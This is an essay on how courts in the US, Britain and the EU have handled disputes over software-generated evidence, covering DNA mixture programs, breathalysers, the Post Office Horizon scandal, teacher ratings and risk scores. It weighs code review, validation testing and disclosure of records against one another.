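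The review uncovered a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data to a part of its memory than will fit. It affected tests with a third breath sample, which the device requests when the first two disagree too much. The Supreme Court of New Jersey explained in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) that the final alcohol figure could be wrong in these cases, although the printout still listed the individual readings correctly. The court ordered prosecutors to recalculate the figure in every pending case with three samples. It also told the state to re-enable a feature that shuts the device down after a catastrophic error.

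The most contested discovery came near the end of testimony by Brian Shaffer, a Draeger programmer. He revealed that the software compensated for aging fuel cells, which respond more slowly and so give low readings. When a control test shows this drift, the software can raise the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. Neither of the independent experts who evaluated the code had noticed this. The defendants argued that the device's two measurements were therefore not independent. That seems right, but the court accepted the adjustment because it was small and corrected a known underestimate. It did, however, require the state to recalibrate the devices every six months instead of every year.

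Testimony and a comparison of test results revealed another problem. An earlier court had misstated how closely the readings had to agree, which made the allowed range too wide. The state official in charge knew the statement was mathematically wrong, but the state still had Draeger reprogram the device to use the wider range. In the court's example, the readings are 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084. Their average is 0.086, so the proper limits are 0.081 and 0.091, and the reading of 0.080 should trigger a third sample. The wider range would accept that reading. Data from Pennsauken, where police had used the older software, showed that the change had almost eliminated third samples. The court refused to let prosecutors rely on two-sample results outside the proper limits.

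The court found the Alcotest reliable, subject to these conditions. It dismissed complaints about the programmers' style as theoretical. It also ordered that future versions print their version number on each report, and required Draeger to offer training on the device to defense lawyers and their experts. Five years later, lawyers for twenty drivers claimed that the state had never made the software revisions. The court upheld the test again, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013).

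In 2018 the court found that Alcotest results were unreliable if the person calibrating the device had skipped a check with a thermometer traceable to national standards. No review of the code could have revealed this failure, because the software could work perfectly and still give an untrustworthy figure.

### The undisclosed function in New York's DNA program

New York City's medical examiner began using FST in April 2011 and applied it in about 1,350 criminal cases over the next six years. For most of that time, the office refused to let defense experts see the code, even under a protective order limiting who could see it and how they could use it. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to give the code to one defense team.

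The team's experts found a function that the office had never disclosed. At each locus, it adds up the population frequencies of the detected alleles. If the total reaches 97 percent in any of four population groups, the program drops the locus from the calculation without notifying the analyst. This can hurt a suspect who has a rare allele that is missing from the sample, because the mismatch is evidence in the suspect's favor. The locus may seem useless for other suspects because nearly everyone's alleles are in the sample.

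The office appears to have added the function within weeks of FST's launch, as a workaround for other problems. By then, New York's forensic science commission had approved the program based on a validation study, and the office did not report the change. An assistant director later said under oath that reporting it was unnecessary because it did not affect the program's methodology.

The news organization ProPublica and a Yale law clinic got the code unsealed, which let Matthews and colleagues measure the effect. They ran FST with the function on and off, using the 439 samples from the office's own validation study, and found that the function dropped data in 104 of them. In 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed to the sample, the verbal label on the result (such as "moderate" or "strong" support) changed 36 times.

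They then compared 40 of the affected samples with 700 people who had not contributed to them. Of the 28,000 results, five changed from excluding the person to including them, and four changed the other way. So the function rarely reversed a conclusion, even in samples chosen because it affected them. But overall it pushed the ratios for non-contributors toward inclusion, and nobody affected could have known. The researchers, several of whom worked for public defenders or as defense experts, found no evidence that the office had meant to disadvantage defendants.

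FST is the best evidence in the record for code review, since outsiders had no reason to suspect that the function existed. The office could also have detected the function's effect with a simple test, by rerunning its validation samples after the change and comparing the old and new calculations. Nearly a quarter of the samples would have been missing at least one locus.

### Two answers on TrueAllele's code

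In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby and found two guns and a ski mask along the escape routes. The DNA on the guns did not meet the standard for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics. Its TrueAllele software linked Pickett to one gun and the mask but did not link the other man to anything.

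Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics and designed TrueAllele, testified for two days at a hearing on the program's reliability. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for the code and the records of how the company had developed and tested it. Perlin answered that the code was a trade secret and would be of no use to them. It had about 170,000 lines, and he estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

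Cybergenetics offered to let a defense expert inspect the code, but only if the expert read it on the company's computer under video surveillance, took all notes by hand, and accepted an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach. Nathaniel Adams, the defense's software expert, objected that he could not examine the program properly without running it. The trial judge denied the defense's request in 2020.

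New Jersey's Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). The judges held that a defendant facing evidence from novel DNA software can get the code and development records under a protective order after showing a particular need for them. A trial judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, whether the company's secrets can be protected, and anything else unusual about the case. The court reasoned that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information, which has little to do with a defendant testing the evidence against him.

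New York's highest court reached a different conclusion the next year in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). John Wakefield had been convicted of a killing in Schenectady on evidence that included TrueAllele results, and he had also asked for the code. The court held that validation studies and acceptance among scientists were enough to admit the results without it. It also rejected his argument that the code was a witness he had a right to confront. Perlin had testified, and an intermediate court had already ruled that his testimony satisfied the confrontation right.

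Wakefield could question the program's designer, who knows more about it than any laboratory analyst, but without the source code he couldn't check whether the answers were complete. Pickett's lawyers would have the code before questioning anyone. Coleman (2026), in *Human Confrontation*, is among the scholars who would require a person to answer questions about the machine even if the defense has the code. The Alcotest case suggests that it helps to have both the code and a witness, because a programmer revealed what two experts had missed in the code.

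Prosecutors asked the New Jersey court to reconsider *Pickett*. According to Cybergenetics, they argued that testing, rather than code review, had exposed the problems in FST and STRmix. The right to see the code remained in place, and a New Jersey judge was still applying it in 2025. But TrueAllele has continued to do well in court. In September 2025, the Hawaii First Circuit Court ruled for the prosecution in a dispute over TrueAllele testimony in a murder case (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order Granting State's Motion*, 2025).

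Courts often cite such rulings as evidence that a program is reliable, which is risky if the earlier courts never saw the code either. New Jersey's highest court has become warier of relying on past acceptance in another field, fingerprint evidence. In June 2026, it ordered a full hearing on the reliability of that evidence despite a century of judicial acceptance, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator*.

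### STRmix and the disputed history of its faults

The judges in *Pickett* relied partly on what had happened with other programs. They wrote that analysts found misleading errors in STRmix in 2015 after the developers had to reveal its code. This account came from outside groups and experts supporting Pickett. Two of the experts, the computer scientists Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, gave a similar account in a declaration for a federal case about TrueAllele. The declaration lists STRmix among the programs whose flaws courts often learned of only through code review (Heimdahl and Matthews, 2020).

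The developers responded two weeks after the ruling. STRmix (2021) counted fourteen coding faults, which the developers call "miscodes", in released versions of the program. Users or developers discovered three of them after noticing odd results. The other eleven were found through parallel calculations, in which someone works through the program's intermediate steps separately and compares the numbers. Outside experts had inspected the code three times and found no fault that affected performance, although some of the fourteen were present at the time.

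The best-known fault affected casework in Queensland, Australia. Heimdahl and Matthews told the *Pickett* court that it affected 60 criminal cases and that the laboratory had to issue new ratios in 24 of them. According to STRmix, the laboratory's own analysts discovered the fault, the corrected figures differed only slightly or not at all, and the corrections were made before the cases went to court. The developers have an interest in this version, but it is specific and has held up better under questioning than Heimdahl's. In *Caneiro*, prosecutors cross-examined Heimdahl about his sources, and the judge concluded that he had taken claims from newspaper articles without checking them.

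This weakens the reasoning in *Pickett*, though probably not the result. The judges could have relied on FST and the Alcotest alone, since court-ordered reviews of both did find problems.

*Caneiro* is the most detailed recent test of what code review achieves. Paul Caneiro, charged with murdering four relatives, challenged two versions of STRmix, and the Superior Court of New Jersey heard twelve days of testimony and argument. Adams had three days with the code of one version. He could not get a working copy to run, partly because he lacked a license file. The judge faulted him for not seeking more help in the eight months before he submitted his report. Another defense expert, Paul Martin, looked over the second version and called the code "quite good", but he had not been hired to look for bugs. The defense conceded that neither man had found any.

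The judge admitted the STRmix results. He accepted that passing a code review does not prove that a program is reliable, and these reviews were not very thorough. But he reasonably complained that the experts were predicting errors they could not identify.

Confidentiality makes this harder to judge. Adams suggested that he had seen serious flaws in earlier reviews of STRmix but could not describe them because of agreements he had signed. The judge held this lack of evidence against him, which is understandable, since otherwise any expert could hint at defects without having to prove them. But the agreements mean that each defense team may have to start over, while the developers learn from every review.

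### One sample, two programs

Comparing programs can also reveal problems. The best-known comparison happened almost by accident, in the case of Oral Nicholas Hillary, a soccer coach charged with the 2011 killing of twelve-year-old Garrett Phillips in Potsdam, New York. Hillary had dated the boy's mother. Prosecutors had a tiny mixed DNA sample from under the boy's fingernails. One program, TrueAllele, gave no useful support for a match. Another, STRmix, later produced a likelihood ratio of roughly 300,000 in favor of Hillary as a contributor.

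Hillary's lawyers asked the judge to exclude the STRmix result. He did so in 2016, because the laboratory that generated the data had not done its own validation of STRmix. He did not have to decide which program was right. The case went to trial, and a judge acquitted Hillary.

Two programs can disagree even if neither has a coding fault. They may treat drop-out differently, for instance, and the worked example shows how much that can change a ratio. So the comparison in Hillary's case didn't show which program to trust, but it did show that a juror who heard only one result would have been misled about how certain the science was.

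Some differences between match statistics are less troubling than they look. The American Civil Liberties Union told the *Pickett* court that programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix diverge, citing a Pennsylvania case in which TrueAllele gave a match statistic of 189 billion and a competing method gave 13,000. STRmix's developers replied that the smaller figure came from an older technique that does not require a computer and ignores much of the data. A more informative method should give a larger number for a true contributor. A fair comparison therefore needs methods that use similar information and, ideally, samples with known contributors.

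### Facial recognition and Cybercheck

Investigators also use software to find suspects, and defendants may then have trouble learning what it did. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey police had video of a store robbery. A New York police analyst ran an image from it through a facial recognition system and reported Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him out of a set of photographs. Arteaga asked for information about the system, including its error rates, any changes the analyst had made to the image, and the other candidates the search returned. The trial judge refused, but the Appellate Division, building on *Pickett*, ordered disclosure.

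Prosecutors in such a case can rely on the witnesses at trial and never mention the software, so no judge has to rule on its reliability. But a witness may well pick a photograph that a computer selected for its resemblance to the robber, even if the man in it is innocent. The list of other candidates may be more useful to the defense than the source code, because it could show that someone else looked just as much like the robber.

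Cybercheck searches public data on the internet and reports that a suspect's devices were near a crime scene at a particular time. Its maker claimed accuracy above 90 percent. Defense lawyers in Akron, Ohio, demanded the code and the basis for that figure, and they challenged the founder's testimony about the product's record. In response, prosecutors withdrew Cybercheck reports from several murder cases. The withdrawals do not prove that the reports were false, but the party offering a machine's output should be able to explain where it came from.

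### Is validation enough?

Developers and many prosecutors believe the way to learn whether software works is to run it on samples with known contributors. The Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office cited a study that combined data from 31 laboratories, covering 2,825 mixtures of three to six people and more than 28 million comparisons with non-contributors. In 2016 a panel of presidential science advisers had found good published evidence only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least a fifth of the DNA. In most of the 31-laboratory study's mixtures, the smallest contributor supplied less than that, so the study largely addresses the panel's concern about the range of mixtures tested.

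The panel had also wanted independent groups to take part, but STRmix's developers helped write the study. Prosecutors asked, "If not them, then who?" The question was reasonable, since one defense expert estimated that he would need six to eight months to evaluate a single laboratory's validation data, and few outsiders will do that unpaid. But the developers were still not independent. TrueAllele's record was weaker on this point. According to Heimdahl and Matthews, 35 of the 36 validation studies in *Pickett* involved people who had worked for Cybergenetics or for law enforcement agencies.

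Defense experts also object that tests can miss faults outside the tested range. Software can work well on thousands of inputs and then change abruptly when some condition is met, as FST did when allele frequencies added up to 97 percent. Developers also revise programs after the studies appear. In a brief supporting Pickett, Upturn (2020), a group that works on technology and justice, argued that programmers can introduce fatal flaws even when the scientific method behind a program is sound. The judge in *Caneiro* replied that a study of one version can support another to the extent that both operate in the same way. That is sensible, but someone has to check what changed, because the people who changed FST believed they had not altered its method.

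| Program | Problem | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Alcotest | Wrong final figure after a third breath sample | Code review |
| Alcotest | Undisclosed adjustment for aging fuel cells, which the court accepted | Testimony from the maker's programmer |
| Alcotest | Readings allowed to differ too much | Testimony, and comparison of results from two software versions |
| FST | Undisclosed function that dropped data | Code review, with later testing to measure the effect |
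| STRmix | Eleven coding faults | Parallel calculation |
| STRmix | Three coding faults | Odd results noticed in use |
| STRmix and TrueAllele | Different answers in the Hillary case | Comparison of programs |

The table probably undercounts what code review could find, since courts have allowed few reviews and some reviewers cannot disclose what they saw. It also doesn't support the strongest claims for validation, such as the *Caneiro* judge's statement that testing with known samples had exposed every coding error in STRmix. By the developers' own count, most of the faults emerged when someone recalculated the intermediate steps, which is more demanding than checking whether the final answer includes the right person. One California criminologist found three faults by redoing the calculations in a spreadsheet. He could do this because STRmix writes out the steps, so a challenger can check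 a particular result without the code.

The trade secret argument is harder to accept. STRmix's code is available to defense experts under a confidentiality agreement, and the program is still the most widely used of its kind in the United States. New Jersey's attorney general conceded in *Pickett* that disclosure would not prejudice the state. The terms of disclosure do matter, since a reviewer with a competing product could misuse the code, but a protective order can exclude such reviewers.

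A working copy of the program may be as useful as its source code. In *Caneiro*, the defense lawyer Christopher Godin, who had trained on STRmix, ran it on a laptop while cross-examining Danielle Reed, the analyst who had tested the evidence. He chose a sample from which she had excluded a member of the defendant's family. When he entered that person as a possible contributor, the program returned a ratio of 9,730 in favor of inclusion. Reed feared that she had made a mistake. After a recess, she explained that her laboratory used to exclude people on the basis of certain incomplete data but had since stopped, so she would no longer exclude this person. The software had worked as intended, and the judge still found Reed credible. Godin had exposed a human judgment made before the program ran, which neither the source code nor a validation study of STRmix would have shown.

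## What happened when people disputed a computer's output without its records?

Britain saw a serious failure to question software properly. The Post Office prosecuted an estimated 736 people between 2000 and 2014, according to Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024), typically using evidence from an accounting system called Horizon. Unlike the American disputes over source code, these cases were mostly about ordinary paperwork, such as error reports, transaction logs and complaints from other branches. The accused did not have these records, which were held by the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu.

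### How Horizon produced a shortfall

Most British post offices are small branches, often inside shops, run by self-employed sub-postmasters. From 1999 the Post Office replaced their paper accounts with a computer system called Horizon, which recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the difference was a shortfall.

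Suppose a branch starts with £10,000 in cash, takes in £3,000 for bills and pays out £2,000 in pensions. It should hold £11,000. If a fault makes Horizon record the £3,000 twice, the system will calculate that the branch should hold £14,000 and report a shortfall of £3,000, though no money has gone missing. Recounting the cash won't show whether the cause was a fault or theft. Someone has to compare the recorded transactions with what happened at the counter.

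The Post Office told sub-postmasters that their contracts required them to repay shortfalls. After a change in 2005, they could not start a new accounting period without paying or agreeing to pay, and Horizon gave them no way to register a dispute. Some who couldn't pay signed accounts stating that the cash was there and hoped the error would correct itself. Signing those accounts was false accounting, a crime that the Post Office could prosecute itself in England and Wales.

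Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, showed a shortfall of about £36,000 at the village branch Josephine Hamilton ran in Hampshire. The Post Office's investigator found no evidence of theft, but the Post Office charged her with theft. It dropped the charge on condition that she plead guilty to false accounting, repay the money and not blame Horizon. Because she pleaded guilty, no court examined whether the money had ever been missing.

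### The presumption that the computer worked

English law once made a computer-produced document inadmissible as proof of its contents unless the party relying on it showed two things. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, as set out in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), there had to be no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The computer also had to have been operating properly, or any malfunction had to have left the document's accuracy unaffected.

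In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. The Law Gazette reports that the commission had concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose" and that courts could presume computers were working properly. The vast majority of the people it consulted agreed. The rule had become easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective who was not a computer expert vouch for a shop's tills. Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

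Lawyers distinguish between the burden of production, the duty to put forward enough evidence to make an issue worth deciding, and the burden of proof, the duty to persuade the court. The presumption that the software worked gives the defendant the burden of production. If the defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it worked.

Presuming that a machine was working properly is sensible for a clock or a set of scales, where faults tend to be obvious to anyone who uses the device. But software can process millions of transactions correctly and fail only under an unusual combination of conditions, without any sign at the counter. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available without access to the system. Sam De Silva, a technology lawyer, told the Law Gazette that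 he didn't think the Law Commission had really understood the nature of software.

Civil courts could reach a similar result without the presumption. In 2007 the Post Office won a lawsuit against Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, over about £25,000. The judge held that Castleton had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. Castleton had no lawyer and could not identify a fault. The court ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

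### The trial of Seema Misra

Seema Misra took over a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005, and it soon showed shortfalls. She suspected her staff, and used her own money and borrowed from relatives to cover the gap. In January 2008 auditors found the branch more than £74,000 short. Misra admitted false accounting but denied theft, and went on trial for theft at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010.

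Her defence had its own expert, Charles McLachlan, and could cross-examine the prosecution's expert, Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who knew Horizon intimately. McLachlan had learned from Castleton's case about the Callendar Square bug, a fault named after a branch in Falkirk where it had caused false discrepancies. Jenkins testified that Fujitsu had fixed the bug in 2006 and that it would have left visible traces.

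McLachlan suggested other possible causes, such as a confusing screen layout or a failed connection. He had asked for Fujitsu's log of known errors and its records of changes to the system, but did not get them. The Post Office supplied transaction data for only part of Misra's time at the branch. He therefore could not show that any of these problems had occurred, and the prosecution could dismiss each suggestion as speculation. Misra's lawyers asked the court more than once to stop the case because of the missing material, without success.

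The prosecutor told the jurors that nobody claimed Horizon was perfect, but that Misra would have noticed a real computer problem. The judge reminded them that there was no direct evidence of theft. No video showed her taking money, and investigators had found no unexplained spending. He asked whether they accepted that Horizon was a tried and tested system, used in thousands of branches for years. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison on a fifteen-month sentence while pregnant with her second child.

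The number of branches proves little about any particular shortfall. Suppose, using invented figures, that 12,000 branches each completed twelve accounts a year, and one account in 10,000 contained a large false shortfall. That would produce about 14 false shortfalls a year. The Post Office prosecuted an average of about 49 people a year, so false shortfalls could have accounted for more than a quarter of its defendants even if the system was right 99.99 percent of the time. Prosecutors chose accounts with large shortfalls rather than a random sample, which is where errors would collect.

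Misra's jury also did not know about a recent fault, the receipts and payments mismatch bug, which had affected about 60 branches. According to notes of a meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff, the bug could affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. The Post Office's criminal lawyers received information about the bug on the Friday before the trial began, but nobody told the defence. The bug could not have caused Misra's shortfall, because it arose in a newer version of Horizon that she had never used. But her lawyers could have questioned Jenkins about a specific fault when he defended the system's reliability.

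After the verdict, a Post Office lawyer told colleagues that the prosecution had destroyed every suggestion the defence made. He hoped the case would deter others from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

The defence's main difficulty was that it had to choose its questions without knowing what Fujitsu's staff had written down. The presumption alone does not explain this verdict, because both sides had called experts and the reliability of Horizon was openly in dispute. Even section 69 might have made no difference, since Jenkins could have testified that the system was working.

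### What the records contained

A group of 555 sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates sued the Post Office in the High Court with outside funding. The Horizon Issues trial, one of the two main trials, was about how the system worked. The Post Office had resisted handing over the known error log, first doubting that it existed and later calling it irrelevant. The claimants obtained it, along with other records that people like Misra had lacked.

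| Record or information | What it contained | Why a defendant needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Known error log | Faults known to Fujitsu's support staff, with advice on handling them | To find faults that could produce a similar shortfall |
| Incident tickets | Problems reported by branches, and Fujitsu's investigations | To show that other branches had the same trouble |
| Audit data | Stored records of branch transactions | To compare Horizon's account with events at the counter |
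| Evidence of remote access | Ways in which Fujitsu staff could add or change branch data | To challenge the claim that only the branch could have made an entry |

In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court (2019) that the original Horizon, in use until 2010, was not remotely robust, and that its replacement also had a significant number of bugs at first. Faults in both could cause false shortfalls. He described the Post Office's insistence on Horizon's reliability as "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

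The Post Office had lost "on virtually every point", according to the Post Office Inquiry's *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), a memo from before the judgment's release. The one exception was that the judge considered the version of Horizon then in use "relatively robust".

Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert, searched the logs and tickets for faults that had affected branch accounts. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, relied partly on statistics to argue that bugs could explain only a tiny share of the claimants' losses. Fraser rejected that calculation. Even a sound estimate of the average effect would not have helped much, since some of the bugs caused large discrepancies at a small number of branches.

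Even the records did not always settle what had happened. In 2013 a Post Office analyst, Helen Rose, examined a disputed transaction at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire. The data appeared to show that the sub-postmaster had reversed a customer's payment, which he denied. Horizon had in fact reversed it automatically after a failed connection. Rose was concerned that the logs did not clearly separate the system's actions from the user's, so a court could have read an accurate log as proof that the sub-postmaster had made the reversal.

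*High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020), written by four of the claimants' barristers, draws the lesson that a party should advance a realistic case backed by careful evidence. That is sound advice, but the barristers in the earlier cases could not have followed it on the technical issues because they didn't have the evidence.

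### The convictions fall

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal considered 42 convictions together in *Josephine Hamilton & Others v Post Office Limited*. The court decided each appeal by asking whether it was a "Horizon case", meaning that the prosecution had depended on Horizon's reliability and had no independent proof of a loss. It quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's and Misra's, and upheld the other three because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to them.

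The court gave two reasons for quashing the 39 convictions. The Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made a fair trial impossible, and prosecuting these people at all was an affront to the public conscience. The second reason is more serious because it concerns the prosecutor's conduct, not only the trial's fairness. The judges accepted Fraser's finding that the Post Office had known about significant problems with Horizon throughout the period, as the London barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2021) explains.

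In the court's view, the Post Office had treated a shortfall on an unreliable system as a definite loss, and then proceeded as if the accused had to prove that there was no loss. The defendants could not do this without the records that the Post Office was withholding. In practice, the presumption required them to prove their innocence, although it had never formally done so.

The court also described advice that the barrister Simon Clarke gave the Post Office in 2013. Clarke wrote that Jenkins had not disclosed bugs he knew about and had breached his duty to the court as an expert. Jenkins later told the public inquiry into the scandal that nobody had properly explained that duty to him. Clarke also warned the Post Office after hearing of an instruction to shred minutes of meetings about Horizon. The Post Office therefore had strong reasons to review its old cases eight years before the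 Court of Appeal quashed these convictions.

Further appeals followed, but reviewing convictions one by one was slow. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed the remaining eligible convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once, and Scotland passed its own law. Counts of the convictions vary. In *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, Dillon puts the total at over 900, including cases brought by prosecutors other than the Post Office.

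Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the inquiry, estimated about 1,000 convictions in the first volume of its report, published in July 2025. He found that some Post Office employees had known, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, but the organization "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data was always accurate. At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal, and about 10,000 were eligible for compensation. Many of them had never been prosecuted but had repaid shortfalls, lost their branches or gone bankrupt.

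### The presumption since 2025

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It suggested confining any reform to evidence that software generates, including accounting programs, fraud detection software and AI. The reform would not cover text messages and photographs, which seems right, since a message that a person wrote raises different questions. But the ministry would also leave out reports extracted from mobile phones and breathalyser readouts, even though a breath tester calculates as well as records, and New Jersey's device had a calculation error.

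The consultation closed in April 2025, and in September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its page to publish a summary of responses "in due course". In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords that section 69 be brought back. She argued that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases, according to Parliament's official record, Hansard (*Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She withdrew the amendment, then returned in March with a more flexible one that would have abolished the presumption. Courts would have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, and other computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

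The government has long objected that almost all criminal cases use some computer evidence, so changing the burden could impede prosecutors. Hansard records that Baroness Kidron responded by asking how computer evidence can remain above the law if it is so common. The minister's comparisons with other countries also weaken the objection. Lord Arbuthnot told the Lords that, according to a letter from her, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a strict authentication procedure. Hansard also records his observation that those countries' criminal courts have continued to function. He believed that the minister preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew her second amendment too.

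The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, was cautious. Its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved narrower amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers. These would promote compliance with existing hearsay law, which already requires proof that information a person fed into a machine was accurate. Such proof could expose a typing mistake, but it would not have caught Horizon duplicating a correct entry. The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not change the part on hearsay, and the presumption survived.

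Restoring section 69 might not be enough either. In the 1990s, while it was still law, some branches used an earlier accounting program called Capture. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for its users, says the program was faulty and that convictions based on it should be overturned. In a March 2026 speech recorded by Hansard, he complained that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal. Flinders (2026) reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that by June an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe. If the campaigners are right, a formal requirement to show that the computer worked did not protect the convicted Capture users.

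### Teachers who could not check their scores

The Houston school district in Texas used a program called EVAAS to rate teachers. The program used students' earlier scores to estimate how well they should do on a test, then compared that estimate with how they did. If a class was expected to average 70 but averaged 66, some of the difference would count against the teacher. The district used the ratings to help decide whose contracts to end.

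The program's owner, SAS, treated its equations and code as trade secrets, and the district did not check the scores itself. Teachers could see their ratings but not reproduce them. The district told teachers that correcting a mistake in one person's data would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and could change everyone else's ratings.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go forward. Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, public employees with a protected interest in their jobs must get enough information to show that the reasons for dismissing them are mistaken. The judge thought a jury could find that the district had not provided that information. He rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, including the argument that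 the ratings were too irrational for the district to use.

The judge wrote that if an agency makes high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. He did not order SAS to reveal its code, but the district might have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. The parties settled later that year, so no jury decided whether it had to. The district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

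### Loomis and the warning label

Eric Loomis got much less from the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Prosecutors linked him to a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a person's record and answers to questions to estimate their risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated Loomis as high risk, and the judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

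In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company would not say how its program weighed his answers. The court replied that he could check whether the answers and the criminal record were correct. That check could reveal a wrong birth date or an arrest that belonged to someone else, but not whether the program gave too much weight to a correct answer.

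The court ruled that judges may consider COMPAS but may not let it determine the sentence, and that they must give other reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also carry written warnings that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders and not individuals, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that researchers in some studies have questioned its treatment of minority offenders. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge had said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

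The warnings may discourage a judge from treating a high score as a fact about the defendant, and they give a defence lawyer something official to cite. But a judge can't learn from them how much to discount the score. If a validation study showed that 30 percent of people with a certain rating reoffended, when the label suggested 60 percent, a judge could adjust. When judges know only that studies "raise questions", one may ignore the score while another follows it as before, and neither can tell who is right. The jury instruction that American rule-makers suggested for AI evidence has the same limitation.

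A warning also doesn't help a person correct the output. It even makes an untested tool easier to keep using, because the court can point to the warning as a safeguard. Wisconsin's warning that nobody had done a local validation study would have been a good reason to require one before using the scores.

### The explanation owed in Europe

European data protection law gives people a more direct right to information. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result, but it cited trade secrets and gave her little beyond general information.

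In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

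For example, a company might tell an applicant that she would have passed with two more years at the same address. She could then check the address history the company held, or argue that moving house has little to do with paying a phone bill. This explanation is more useful than the Loomis warnings because it is about her own case, but it doesn't show that the score predicts anything. A company could clearly explain a worthless rule, and only a test against what borrowers later did would show that it was worthless.

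The court also ruled that if Dun & Bradstreet believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs both sides' interests and decides what CK may see. A national law cannot require that trade secrets always come first.

### Who should carry the burdens?

Many proposals for reform combine the duty to produce records with the duty to prove that the system is reliable, but the two are better kept apart. Probable Futures, a British research project on AI in law enforcement, proposes that developers and the prosecution should have to prove reliability. This is fair in a serious dispute, since they are best placed to do it. But requiring a full demonstration for every till receipt or phone record would be expensive and mostly confirm what nobody doubts, so the rule committee's worry about this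 is reasonable.

The worry applies much less to records. Fujitsu already kept its error log and incident tickets because its staff needed them to run Horizon. Giving the defence the relevant entries would have taken far less work than proving the whole system sound, and would have shown which cases needed that proof. A defendant should not have to identify a particular fault before getting the records. Misra's lawyers could not name the bugs in a log they had not seen, and the Post Office could then cite their vagueness as a reason to refuse.

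A party that relies on a system's output but doesn't control the records can still ask for them when it buys the system. Houston's school district chose to use ratings that it could not check, and the court treated that as the district's responsibility. The same approach in a criminal court would stop prosecutors from relying on software whose vendor refused to open its records. Courts would lose some reliable evidence this way, particularly from vendors with no stake in the case, but it's better for the prosecution to bear that loss than for the defendant to bear the risk of a hidden fault.

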